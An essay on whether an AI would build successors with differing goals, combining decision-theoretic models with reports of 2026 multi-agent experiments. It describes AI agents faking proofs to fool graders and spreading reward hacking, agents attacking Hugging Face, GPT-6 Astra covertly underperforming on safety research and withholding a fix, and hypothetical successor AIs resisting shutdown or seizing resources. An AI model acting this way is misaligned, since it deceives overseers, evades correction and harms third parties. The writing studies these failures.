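Neither method suits a helper that will always be limited. If the paperclip mind wants a million simple miners with poor memories, it needs their love of new places to last as long as they do. The helpers that permanently have other goals would then mostly be the simplest ones, while those able to understand its plans would want only paperclips.

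## What the maker loses if successors work against it

A miner that forgets where it has dug may waste its maker's iron, but it is unlikely to take over the factory. A more capable successor might take it over, because the maker has plenty of metal, electricity and computing power, and these would usually help the successor achieve its final goals, whatever they are.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and needs money to do it. The agent creates a sub-agent that wants only money. The sub-agent may suggest plans that look like ordinary ways of getting rich but would destroy the world.

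Researchers who love mathematics in general could do similar harm to a maker that wants only a map of branch B. They might run knot theory on computers the maker had set aside for B. They would have a reason to stop the maker from switching them off, since they can't prove theorems while off. They could also build successors, which by the usual reasoning would love mathematics and not care about the map. Or they could bargain. If the maker would win a fight but lose 30 per cent of its computers, it does better to concede any smaller share, and the researchers can work this out too.

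### How much risk a gain is worth

Let the maker's output without such successors be 1. If the successors cooperate, they raise it to 1 + g. With probability q, they instead take a share s of everything permanently and leave the maker with 1 − s. The maker gains on average if

(1 − q)(1 + g) + q(1 − s) > 1

which simplifies to

(1 − q) × g > q × s

So the highest risk worth taking is q = g/(g + s):

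| Gain if the successors cooperate | Highest risk if they would take everything | Highest risk if they would take 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 900% | 90% | 97% |
| 20% | 17% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% |

A weak paperclip mind that expects to get 1 per cent of the world's iron, but could get 10 per cent with aggressive successors, is in the top row. It has so little to lose that it should accept up to a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. A singleton that expects to make 99 per cent of all possible paperclips is in the bottom row, because even perfect successors could add only about 1 per cent.

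The singleton's caution depends on how close it is to the best possible outcome, which isn't the same as how much it owns. A mind that owned every computer in the world could still be bad at finding theorems, and better researchers might then raise its output a great deal.

The loss is permanent, so the maker must also measure the gain over its whole future. Enthusiasts might raise output by 20 per cent for a thousand years, after which the maker would have caught up without them. If the maker expects to last a million years, g is only 0.2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0002, and it should refuse any risk greater than about one in 5,000 of losing everything. A patient maker therefore has little reason to take risks just to get its results sooner.

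Bostrom suggests that a singleton may forgo technologies that could threaten its stability or make its collapse worse if it isn't certain that it will remain stable. A world government, for example, might not develop a technology that would make rebellion easier, even if the technology also had good uses. Capable minds with goals of their own seem to be a technology of this kind.

### Why copying the goal may not work

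The break-even calculation compares creating successors with other goals to a perfectly safe alternative. A maker that tries to give its successors its own goal may not have such an alternative.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI deciding whether to build a better AI faces the same alignment problem as people do. In Salib's example, a paperclip AI creates a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI begins to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. When the maker tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys the maker.

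The paperclip AI could have copied its own objective instead, but this might also have failed. If its objective is "make as many paperclips as I can", a copy will care only about the paperclips that the copy makes, and the two will compete for the same metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because an AI would learn very little from a reward that arrived whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip. The problem doesn't arise if the AI values every paperclip equally, whoever makes it.

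Training can also produce a goal the trainer didn't intend. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. It had learned to value keys as well as chests.

Suppose a paperclip AI has learned in the same way to value bending metal, and it trains a successor with the objective its own designers used. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster, and comes to value casting. It does better on the designers' objective, but it is a disaster for its maker, which values bending. The maker can't easily copy its own goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that it can't interpret.

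An exact duplicate would need no training, but it would be no more capable than the original. Salib adds that large groups, such as governments and corporations, often act in ways that don't match their members' goals.

If a maker can't copy its goal reliably, it has to choose how, and how much, its successors' goals will differ from its own. Say that attempted copies would make 1,000 paperclips but have a 10 per cent chance of wanting something else and taking everything, so the maker can expect 900. Diggers with a deliberately modest goal might make only 930 but have a 2 per cent chance of taking everything. The maker can then expect about 0.98 × 930 = 911, so it should choose the diggers. A failed copy can be especially dangerous because its maker meant it to turn every atom into paperclips, and if its goal is only slightly wrong, it probably still wants every atom.

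### How errors grow over generations

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goal, assuming that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped this assumption but kept the rest of the model, including the discount factor γ.

If the agent's choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, measured from the present, then after t steps of possible self-modification it may have lost as much as

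ε/γᵗ⁻¹

of the value still available to it, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A change that does serious damage much later looks like a small mistake today, so a slightly careless agent may accept it.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.07 at the twentieth and 1.7 at the fiftieth. By the 67th step, the agent may have lost all 10 units it could have had. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every careless agent will lose this much.

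An agent that chooses perfectly but starts with a slightly wrong utility function does much better. It protects that function as carefully as it would the right one. If the function is wrong by at most ε at each step, then however long the agent runs, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 in this example.

A maker planning a long line of successors should therefore consider how carefully each generation will choose the next, as well as the first generation's goal. A careful successor with a slightly wrong goal may serve the maker better than a careless one with the right goal.

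### Trusting a mind one can't predict

Demski and Garrabrant call the maker's task robust delegation. Each side has all the power in a sense, the maker because it decides exactly what to build and the successor because it is much more intelligent. Even a successor that wants to help must work out what its maker wants in situations the maker can't understand. They compare this to helping a toddler whose ideas about the world make little sense.

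The maker can't check a smarter successor by predicting each of its actions, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. Researchers use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about whether a smarter mind can be trusted without knowing exactly what it will do. Similarly, people planning a drive through an unfamiliar city choose the route in advance and trust their future selves to handle each turn of the wheel.

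In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version of this called the tiling agents problem, in which an agent wants to be sure that its future selves keep serving its goals. One difficulty comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose the maker and its successor use the same rules of proof, and the successor takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. To approve the successor without reading its proofs, the maker would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

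Löb's theorem shows that a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. A maker that could prove that conditional for every P could therefore prove every P, including the false ones, which would make its reasoning worthless.

Trusting the future without a reason leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. A paperclip mind might need to start a factory but not care which day it does so. If it assumes every morning that a later self will start the factory, it will keep putting off the job and the factory will never open. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant reported positive results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

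These obstacles matter less to a maker that can accept some risk. It can meet the break-even condition without proving that q is zero, because q only has to be low enough, and test results can lower it. But a singleton with little to gain needs a very low q, and tests may not be able to show that q is that low if the successor is smarter than its tester.

### Would an AI refuse to build a better one?

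A capable AI might decline to build a successor if doing so is this risky. Salib thinks this is likely because of the order in which an AI would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. Recognising the danger looks easiest, because to improve itself on purpose, an AI must already understand that it has goals and that a more capable version might act differently. Alignment looks hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable AI with a particular goal.

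An AI that acquired the abilities in that order would know how to improve itself but would wait until it could do so safely. Salib therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also points out that the AI could not count on undoing a mistake, because a successor with a new goal would want to keep that goal.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) uses an economic model to describe a single-objective optimiser that creates minds with other goals, but only weak ones. In the model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one, and an AI can improve only by switching on specialist AIs with their own goals. A paperclip AI won't switch on a specialist in gaining power, because the specialist would keep whatever it seized and could take the paperclip AI's resources too. But it will switch on specialists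 in research, because it can withhold resources from them.

The paperclip AI might tell the power specialist to hand over the power it has gained and then stop. Gans replies that stopping means the specialist must switch itself off for good. If the specialist thinks there is any chance its maker will need it again, it will keep running and gathering power.

Gans admits that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. The model may also understate the danger from research AIs, because it lets only AIs that specialise in gaining power do so. A real research AI could benefit from more computers, so it might seek power to help its research.

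The more common view is that AIs will improve themselves if they can. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they will because being smarter helps with almost any goal. This is a point about g, whereas Salib's is about q, so an AI would have to weigh the two. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next year may have almost nothing to lose, so even by Salib's reasoning it might accept a risk that a secure singleton would refuse.

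Rivals can also push a maker into a risk that it would refuse if it were alone. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows this with a game in which each of two players can start a process of AIs building better AIs. Whoever starts one gains 1, and the expected damage to both players is r. If r is 1.5, a player with no rival should hold back, since it would lose 0.5 by going ahead. But suppose that either all such processes are disastrous or none are, so that a second one adds no further danger. A player's payoffs are then:

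| | Rival goes ahead | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player goes ahead | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player holds back | −1.5 | 0 |

Each player should do whatever it expects the other to do. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. Both would be better off without candles, and Conitzer thinks they should be able to agree on that.

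Salib hopes that AIs would find such agreements easier than people do, because there may be only a few AIs and they may be able to show each other their code. But an agreement has to include every maker able to go ahead, and a maker that doesn't care what its successors want would have no reason to join.

The pause that Salib predicted hadn't happened by November 2026, when Conitzer wrote that AI companies were starting to pursue self-improving AI. This is weak evidence about the argument, because people were making the decision, but it shows that makers who understand the danger may still go ahead.

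### How much a small difference matters

The share s measures what the maker loses by its own standard. If successors take everything but create a future that is 60 per cent as good for the maker as its own would have been, s is only 0.4. A 20 per cent gain would then justify a risk of up to 33 per cent.

Value fragility is the claim that even slightly different goals usually make s close to 1. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states it roughly like this: if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other.

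*Embedded Agency* describes how this could happen. Two measures may agree in ordinary situations but diverge when someone pushes one of them to an extreme. The miner that loved new places might have done nothing worse than abandon a rich seam once it had a good map. If it controlled the whole planet, it might dig up the paperclip factory because nobody had dug there before.

Carlsmith has several doubts about value fragility. The argument for it seems to need extreme optimisation, and it isn't clear how extreme, or whether advanced agents would optimise that hard. Paperclips are also a misleading example of a slight difference in values, since a love of paperclips is very different from human values. Two agents with nearly the same idea of honesty might behave alike in most situations, at least while their options are limited. Carlsmith would like a more rigorous account of when value fragility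 holds.

If it does hold, it also affects q. The maker and the successor would each expect a future under the other to be almost worthless, so the successor would have more reason to rebel. Creating many successors with different goals might not help. Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for the common hunch that a powerless agent should expect a better future if many others shape it than if a single agent controls it.

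### Limits on successors and what they cost

A maker could give each successor a narrow interest, such as caring about only one mine. But Bostrom points out that an agent which cares about only one small region can still use resources from everywhere else. It could build computers to plan for the region and defences to protect it. A narrow interest also becomes useless to the maker when the mine runs out.

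Withholding resources, as Gans suggests, reduces both the gain and the possible loss. Suppose a maker puts successors in charge of a tenth of its mines instead of all of them. The gain falls from 20 per cent to 2, and the possible loss from everything to a tenth. The highest acceptable risk is still 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1), or 17 per cent. The limit therefore helps only if it makes rebellion less likely or cuts the possible loss by a larger proportion than the gain. It probably would make rebellion less likely, since successors with a tenth of the mines can't easily overpower a maker with the rest. But if they could still find a way to take everything, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 2 per cent.

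Starting with a few successors also lets the maker watch how they behave before it builds more. But a patient successor might cooperate until it was strong enough to work against the maker.

Giving successors short lives wastes training. If a miner needs 20 days to learn its job, it spends a fifth of a 100-day life learning, but only a twentieth of a 400-day life. A short life also doesn't stop a successor from caring about what happens afterwards. A mathematician that wants more theorems, whoever proves them, might spend its last days building a replacement that lives longer. The maker could make it care only about the theorems it proves this week, but then it would neglect any problem that takes a month.

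A goal that takes few resources to satisfy needs careful design, even though it seems safer. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it may keep gathering resources to check that there are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain. He specifies that the agent loses nothing by using the extra resources, which suggests penalising each check as a remedy. If another check would raise its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the check is worth 0.0009 to an agent that values success at 1. An agent that also subtracts 0.001 for every check will stop. It will then do no more work, so a maker that wanted a lot of iron would need many such agents as miners.

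The maker could also leave its successors enough to keep them content. Carlsmith notes that an agent's incentives change greatly if a small amount of resources gives it 99 per cent of what it could ever want and it needs whole galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. Suppose the maker gives such a successor 1 per cent of its resources, enough to provide that 99 per cent, and a failed rebellion would leave the successor with nothing. The successor should rebel only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. A successor that valued every additional computer equally should rebel if its chance was above 1 per cent. The maker gains from the arrangement if the successor's work brings in more than the successor receives, but the successor also has to believe that the maker will keep providing its share.

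All these limits can fail if a successor builds other minds. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a quantilizer, an agent that avoids extreme plans by choosing at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of its options instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors equally restrained. A miner that wants only 32 tonnes of iron might likewise build a tireless guard to protect the iron. The maker could forbid its successors from building anything that thinks, but it would then have to design every helper itself and keep checking that none had broken the rule.

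## What present AI systems show about delegating to other AIs

AI models already direct, check and help to train other AI models, but none of them is a single-objective optimiser. Companies train them to follow instructions, keep rules and be helpful, and a model that delegates work is usually passing on a person's goal. Their behaviour therefore can't show what such an optimiser would choose, but it does show something about the helpers it might have, including how much checking they need and whether they change once they work together.

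### A thousand copies and a proof checker

In 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model spent 11 days rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic, the agents wrote 13 million lines, and people's only mathematical input was occasional instructions, such as to finish a certain theorem soon.

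*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма* (2026), reports that one agent led and 999 helped. It also reports that Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 intermediate results), along with a short outline and some lemmas from the first run.

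In the first ten minutes, the leader set up a database where helpers could claim tasks and record finished work. It then put 16 or 17 helpers on each statement. After about 27 minutes, the helpers had proved three. The leader set aside 47 statements that the helpers thought too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, helpers began to create subtasks without waiting for orders. One agent had estimated a less than 1 per cent chance of proving the hardest statement, but about 750 helpers broke it into 2,418 subtasks and proved it. The whole run took 28.7 hours.

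These helpers were copies of the same model with different tasks. Once a company has trained a model, it can run a thousand copies without installing a goal in each one. Checking the work also took little effort, because a result counted only when Lean had accepted it. A supervisor with Lean doesn't need to understand knot theory to know that a knot theorist's proof is valid. Salamon's example assumes that mathematicians are hard to supervise, so it is weakest when applied to mathematics.

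Lean can't check whether a theorem is needed, but the agents wasted little effort on irrelevant ones. In the first run they proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them (97 per cent) in the final proof. However, they knew roughly which results they would need, because Andrew Wiles had already proved the main theorem and they followed a published simplification of his proof. A mind exploring a new branch of mathematics has no such guide, and enthusiasts might still be useful there.

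In early attempts at the first proof, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, even though they shared a goal. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. A maker with perfect copies of itself may therefore still need to devote resources to coordinating them.

Helpers with their own goals would probably take more work to manage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

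### Work that is harder to check

Programmers have tests instead of proofs, and tests cover only part of what makes a program good. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents work without active human intervention to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

As Raymond (2026) reports in *AIが“一から”Cコンパイラを作る 16体のClaudeチームが成功*, the compiler passed about 99 per cent of a demanding set of tests and could build the Linux kernel, but it produced less efficient code than an expert's compiler would. Carlini focused mainly on designing the tests, because agents work towards whatever the tests measure and go wrong if the tests are incomplete. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter tests. The tests took a lot of work, but they spared him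 from having to watch the agents.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's researcher neglected thinking because its supervisor rewarded it for theorems. Carlini's agents had much the same problem, even though they had no interest in a subject to distract them. A maker that delegates to copies of itself will still have this problem if the copies judge their success by a test that leaves out part of what the maker wants.

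Agents can also exploit flaws in an automatic grader. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026), as summarised by the technology site tbreak, describes one run in which AI agents honestly solved 37 problems before one of them found a way to trick the grader. That agent shared the trick through a common library, and the swarm used fake proofs to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, some by auditing the fakes or warning others, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

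Each helper that a maker adds can share the work, but it might also find a flaw in the maker's checker. Even a sound checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic guarded against this by using a separate program to compare the agents' statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the one in Lean's main library.

Much other work, such as business advice, has no automatic checker. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports on a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS that compared single agents with teams on 12 simulated tasks. On every task, the teams did better at the commercial aim and worse on ethics.

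In one task, a bank wanted higher profit margins from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers on the grounds that such lending was predatory. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

The researchers blamed the way the teams divided their work. An agent that only had to calculate financial projections didn't think about the whole problem. Agents that ignored ethics also ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two earlier models.

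A ruthless optimiser wouldn't mind losing the ethics when it delegates, but it could lose something it does care about in the same way. For example, a helper fetching cocoa for a cake will look after the eggs only if it keeps the cake in mind. A copy with a narrow job that isn't told about the rest of the task may act as though it wanted cocoa for its own sake. The copy still has its maker's goal, so this doesn't add to value diversity, but it can cause some of the damage that different goals would.

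### Habits that spread

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

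In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether each piece had been accepted or rejected. There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These results for that model come from several of the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
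| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem, after an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after an empty record on the last one | 32% |

Even in teams whose record was still empty, and so held no example to follow, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

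A maker that tested one helper alone could get a very misleading result. Suppose each of 16 helpers has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69 per cent. If the system accepts that cheat and the others see it, nearly all of them may cheat too.

Verifying one copy on behalf of the whole workforce also saves less work if copies with the same weights and instructions behave differently depending on what the AIs they work with have done. The maker would have to keep checking them.

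However, the change in Vaid's agents carried over only weakly to new agents. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent if the first agent had seen an empty record. A maker might therefore undo most of the damage by restarting its helpers.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of its six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

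Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record showed that the system had accepted it.

The agents probably hadn't acquired a final goal of cheating. In their written reasoning, they often cited the earlier acceptance as if it were permission. A paperclip mind's managers might similarly still want paperclips but start to count any bit of bent wire as one after seeing the head office accept one manager's inflated count. Some models resist such examples. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

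A less controlled case occurred in July 2026, when agents running OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate through an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum had worked out how to carry out the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 active agents joined in.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* explains that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to work together towards objectives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that this training may have taught the models to copy their peers in general, even misbehaving ones. One agent noted that an attack was outside its intended scope but continued, giving the reason "peers doing it".

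If that is right, OpenAI's agents were something like the miner with a love of digging. OpenAI rewarded cooperation because it was useful, and the agents kept cooperating even where it didn't help. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that nobody yet knows how strongly the behaviour spread. Agents were unlikely to find the forum unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may only have given them an excuse.

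### A helper that quietly does less

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that their GPT-6 Astra model was working badly on some AI safety research. It abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. One project made no progress for days until a researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its findings in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes the report at length, and *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives further figures.

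To test the suspicion, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The two versions differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed almost equally well on both.

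OpenAI then removed various attempts from the comparison to see what explained the gap:

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where Astra's reasoning showed a decision to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also those where its reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that Astra's scruples had an effect even when it never openly decided to act on them, though the tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which also suggests excessive caution. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was following a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's reasoning.

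A maker can use these figures to estimate how much output it might lose to its helpers' scruples. Astra did 10/16, or about 63 per cent, as much on the tasks that troubled it. If a fifth of a maker's jobs troubled its helpers to the same degree, it would lose about 7.5 per cent of its output. A paperclip-maximising AI might accept that loss if suppliers would sell steel on credit only to buyers with a conscience.

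Concealing a refusal could do more harm than the lost work. If a miner that loves wetlands openly refuses to dig under one, its maker can send another miner, but if it falsely reports that the rock is too hard, the maker may give up on a rich seam. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Neel Nanda making a similar point about Astra, that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. A maker that gives helpers values of their own would therefore want them to value candour too. That may be hard to achieve, since *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that its next models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

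OpenAI hadn't meant to give Astra these scruples. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the programs that graded Astra's work during this training tended to score quietly doing less above refusing or finishing the job, but OpenAI couldn't show that this was the cause. This is therefore better evidence that makers struggle to instil the goals they intend than that they should deliberately instil goals different from their own.

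A little evidence also suggests that a helper's interests can improve its work. Mowshowitz quotes Keltan, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and makes videos about the risks of AI. Keltan finds that Claude takes an active interest in these videos and usually gets them right on the first try, while Astra can need hours of revisions. Yet Keltan and Astra took an hour to make about 20 usable videos for a youth arts project. This is one person's impression of two models that differ in many other ways, so we can't tell whether interest or skill explains the difference in their work.

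### Traits passed on in training

A model can pass on its traits unintentionally. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of the same original model, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards, even though the lists contained only numbers. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

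The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes won't move the student away from the teacher. Later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect is fragile and that rephrasing the prompts usually suppresses it.

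Salib's paperclip AI couldn't rely on this effect to pass on its goal, because a much more capable successor would probably start from a different model. The finding matters more to a maker that wants a close copy of itself to have a different goal. If the maker writes the training material itself, it may shift the copy towards its own preferences. But naming an owl when asked for a favourite animal is very different from wanting owls as a final goal, and a final goal may not spread as easily.

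A model that helps to train others could also shape them deliberately. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic tells Claude that when it works on other models, it should shape them only as its instructions and the intentions behind them allow, and not to preserve its own traits. This requirement is the reverse of goal-content integrity, and Anthropic has to state it because a model with its own goals might do otherwise.

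In one case that IT之家 describes, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring, as an experiment, and asked Astra for help with the code. Astra saw that a certain fix might let the experiment go ahead, so it withheld the fix and didn't tell the researchers. Astra let its own scruples influence what the other model would learn, though it wasn't trying to give that model its own goal.

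## Whether the successors would differ in values, last, and matter

The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem shared a database, so each could quickly see what the others had finished. A mind that wanted to turn a galaxy into paperclips couldn't coordinate its helpers this way, because some of its messages would take thousands of years to arrive. It would have to leave most decisions to local minds.

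Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who writes the blog *Structure and Guarantees*, sees a possible benefit in this. Chlipala argues that many final goals, even one as dull as making paperclips, would lead a competent AI to fill the universe with intelligent individuals.

### Why one mind isn't enough

An AI that knows little about the universe should expect surprises, such as unfamiliar natural disasters or rivals it hasn't met. A heap of paperclips can't respond to a surprise, so the AI has to turn some of its matter into minds that can. These minds must also be close to whatever goes wrong. Trading firms already pay to keep their computers near stock exchanges, because short delays lose them money. In space the delays are much longer:

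| Distance | One-way signal | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Earth to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |

A mining team on Mars could ask Earth about a strange rock and get an answer within the hour. But if hostile machines landed near Proxima Centauri and doubled in number every week, they would have time for more than 400 doublings before the first order from Earth arrived. They would run out of matter long before then.

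Chlipala expects the scattered minds to become distinct individuals. News would reach them at different times, so they might disagree even about what had happened. They would also face different conditions, and a mind that carried only the knowledge it needed locally could make routine decisions with less computing power than one that carried everything its civilisation knew. If two factions competed, the one that specialised this way would tend to win.

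These individuals might all have the same final goal, as Chlipala admits, but they would still be individuals. Almost any two people share more than 99.5 per cent of their DNA. Identical twins are two people even if they would give the same answers to a survey about their values.

The twins are separate individuals with the same values. Distance gives a maker a reason to let its helpers decide for themselves, but not to give them different goals. It even strengthens the case for giving them the maker's own goal, because that goal leads to the right decisions in situations nobody foresaw. A manager near Proxima Centauri that loves digging might serve the paperclip mind well until something unexpected happened, and then make the wrong decisions for eight and a half years before a correction could arrive.

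Distance also changes the choice between Salamon's mathematicians. A maker that learns of every mistake four years late can hardly supervise its successors, so it has to choose between exact copies and unsupervised enthusiasts.

One reader objected to Chlipala that the helpers' values would drift unless the maker solved the alignment problem in a way that held up in every unexpected circumstance. *The Last Paperclip*, a short story about an AI that spreads across billions of light years, shows what mild drift might look like. Parts of the AI prefer different designs for their probes and sometimes fight something like religious wars over them. They all still agree that paperclips matter most, so these are mainly differences of belief. If two regions disagreed about whether bent wire counted as a paperclip, and needed 200,000 years to exchange views, they could end up with different final goals,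 though the maker would have prevented this if it could.

### Different methods and different goals

Many arguments for diversity concern only beliefs, skills or methods, and so say nothing about final goals.

A well-known example is Lu Hong and Scott Page's result in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The mathematician Abigail Thompson describes their simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Agents search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value, for the highest value. Each agent is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible agents. The agent (12, 4, 13) looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13. It repeats the list until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a team, another agent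 then continues from the point where the first got stuck.

In a simulation, ten randomly chosen agents did better together than the ten agents that had done best alone. The usual explanation is that the best agents are too alike, so they get stuck in the same places. When Thompson reran the simulation, three of the ten best agents used the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders.

Thompson thinks Hong and Page's result shows the value of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. Teams that Thompson picked to be as different as possible did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Thompson calls trivial. It assumes that any agent working alone will sometimes fail, that all of them together never will, and that extra copies of an agent add nothing. These assumptions immediately imply that the whole group beats any number of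 copies of its best member. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes more mildly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't give reliable evidence of when it does.

Thompson finds the assumption about copies absurd for people, since ten house painters wouldn't paint the same wall ten times, as ten copies of an algorithm might. A maker of minds could have this problem because it can run exact copies. But it can also give each copy a different task, much as Anthropic's lead agent gave its 999 helpers different statements to prove.

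Whoever is right about Hong and Page's simulation, every agent in it searches for the highest value of the same function. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* describes the agents as differing in how they encode a problem and try to solve it. An optimiser persuaded by Hong and Page would give the agents it creates different search methods and the same goal.

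Much of the other research on group problem solving makes the same assumption. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, review several families of models and find that groups reach better solutions to hard problems when something stops them from agreeing too soon. Sparse contact, noisy messages, stubbornness and slight distrust of outsiders can all help. In one experiment, players invented potions by combining ingredients, and good potions could become ingredients for better ones. None of the groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work escaped the path set by its early discoveries, while more than half of the groups with limited contact did. (The evidence from people is mixed. In another large experiment, fully connected groups did best, apparently because their members kept exploring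 different solutions anyway.)

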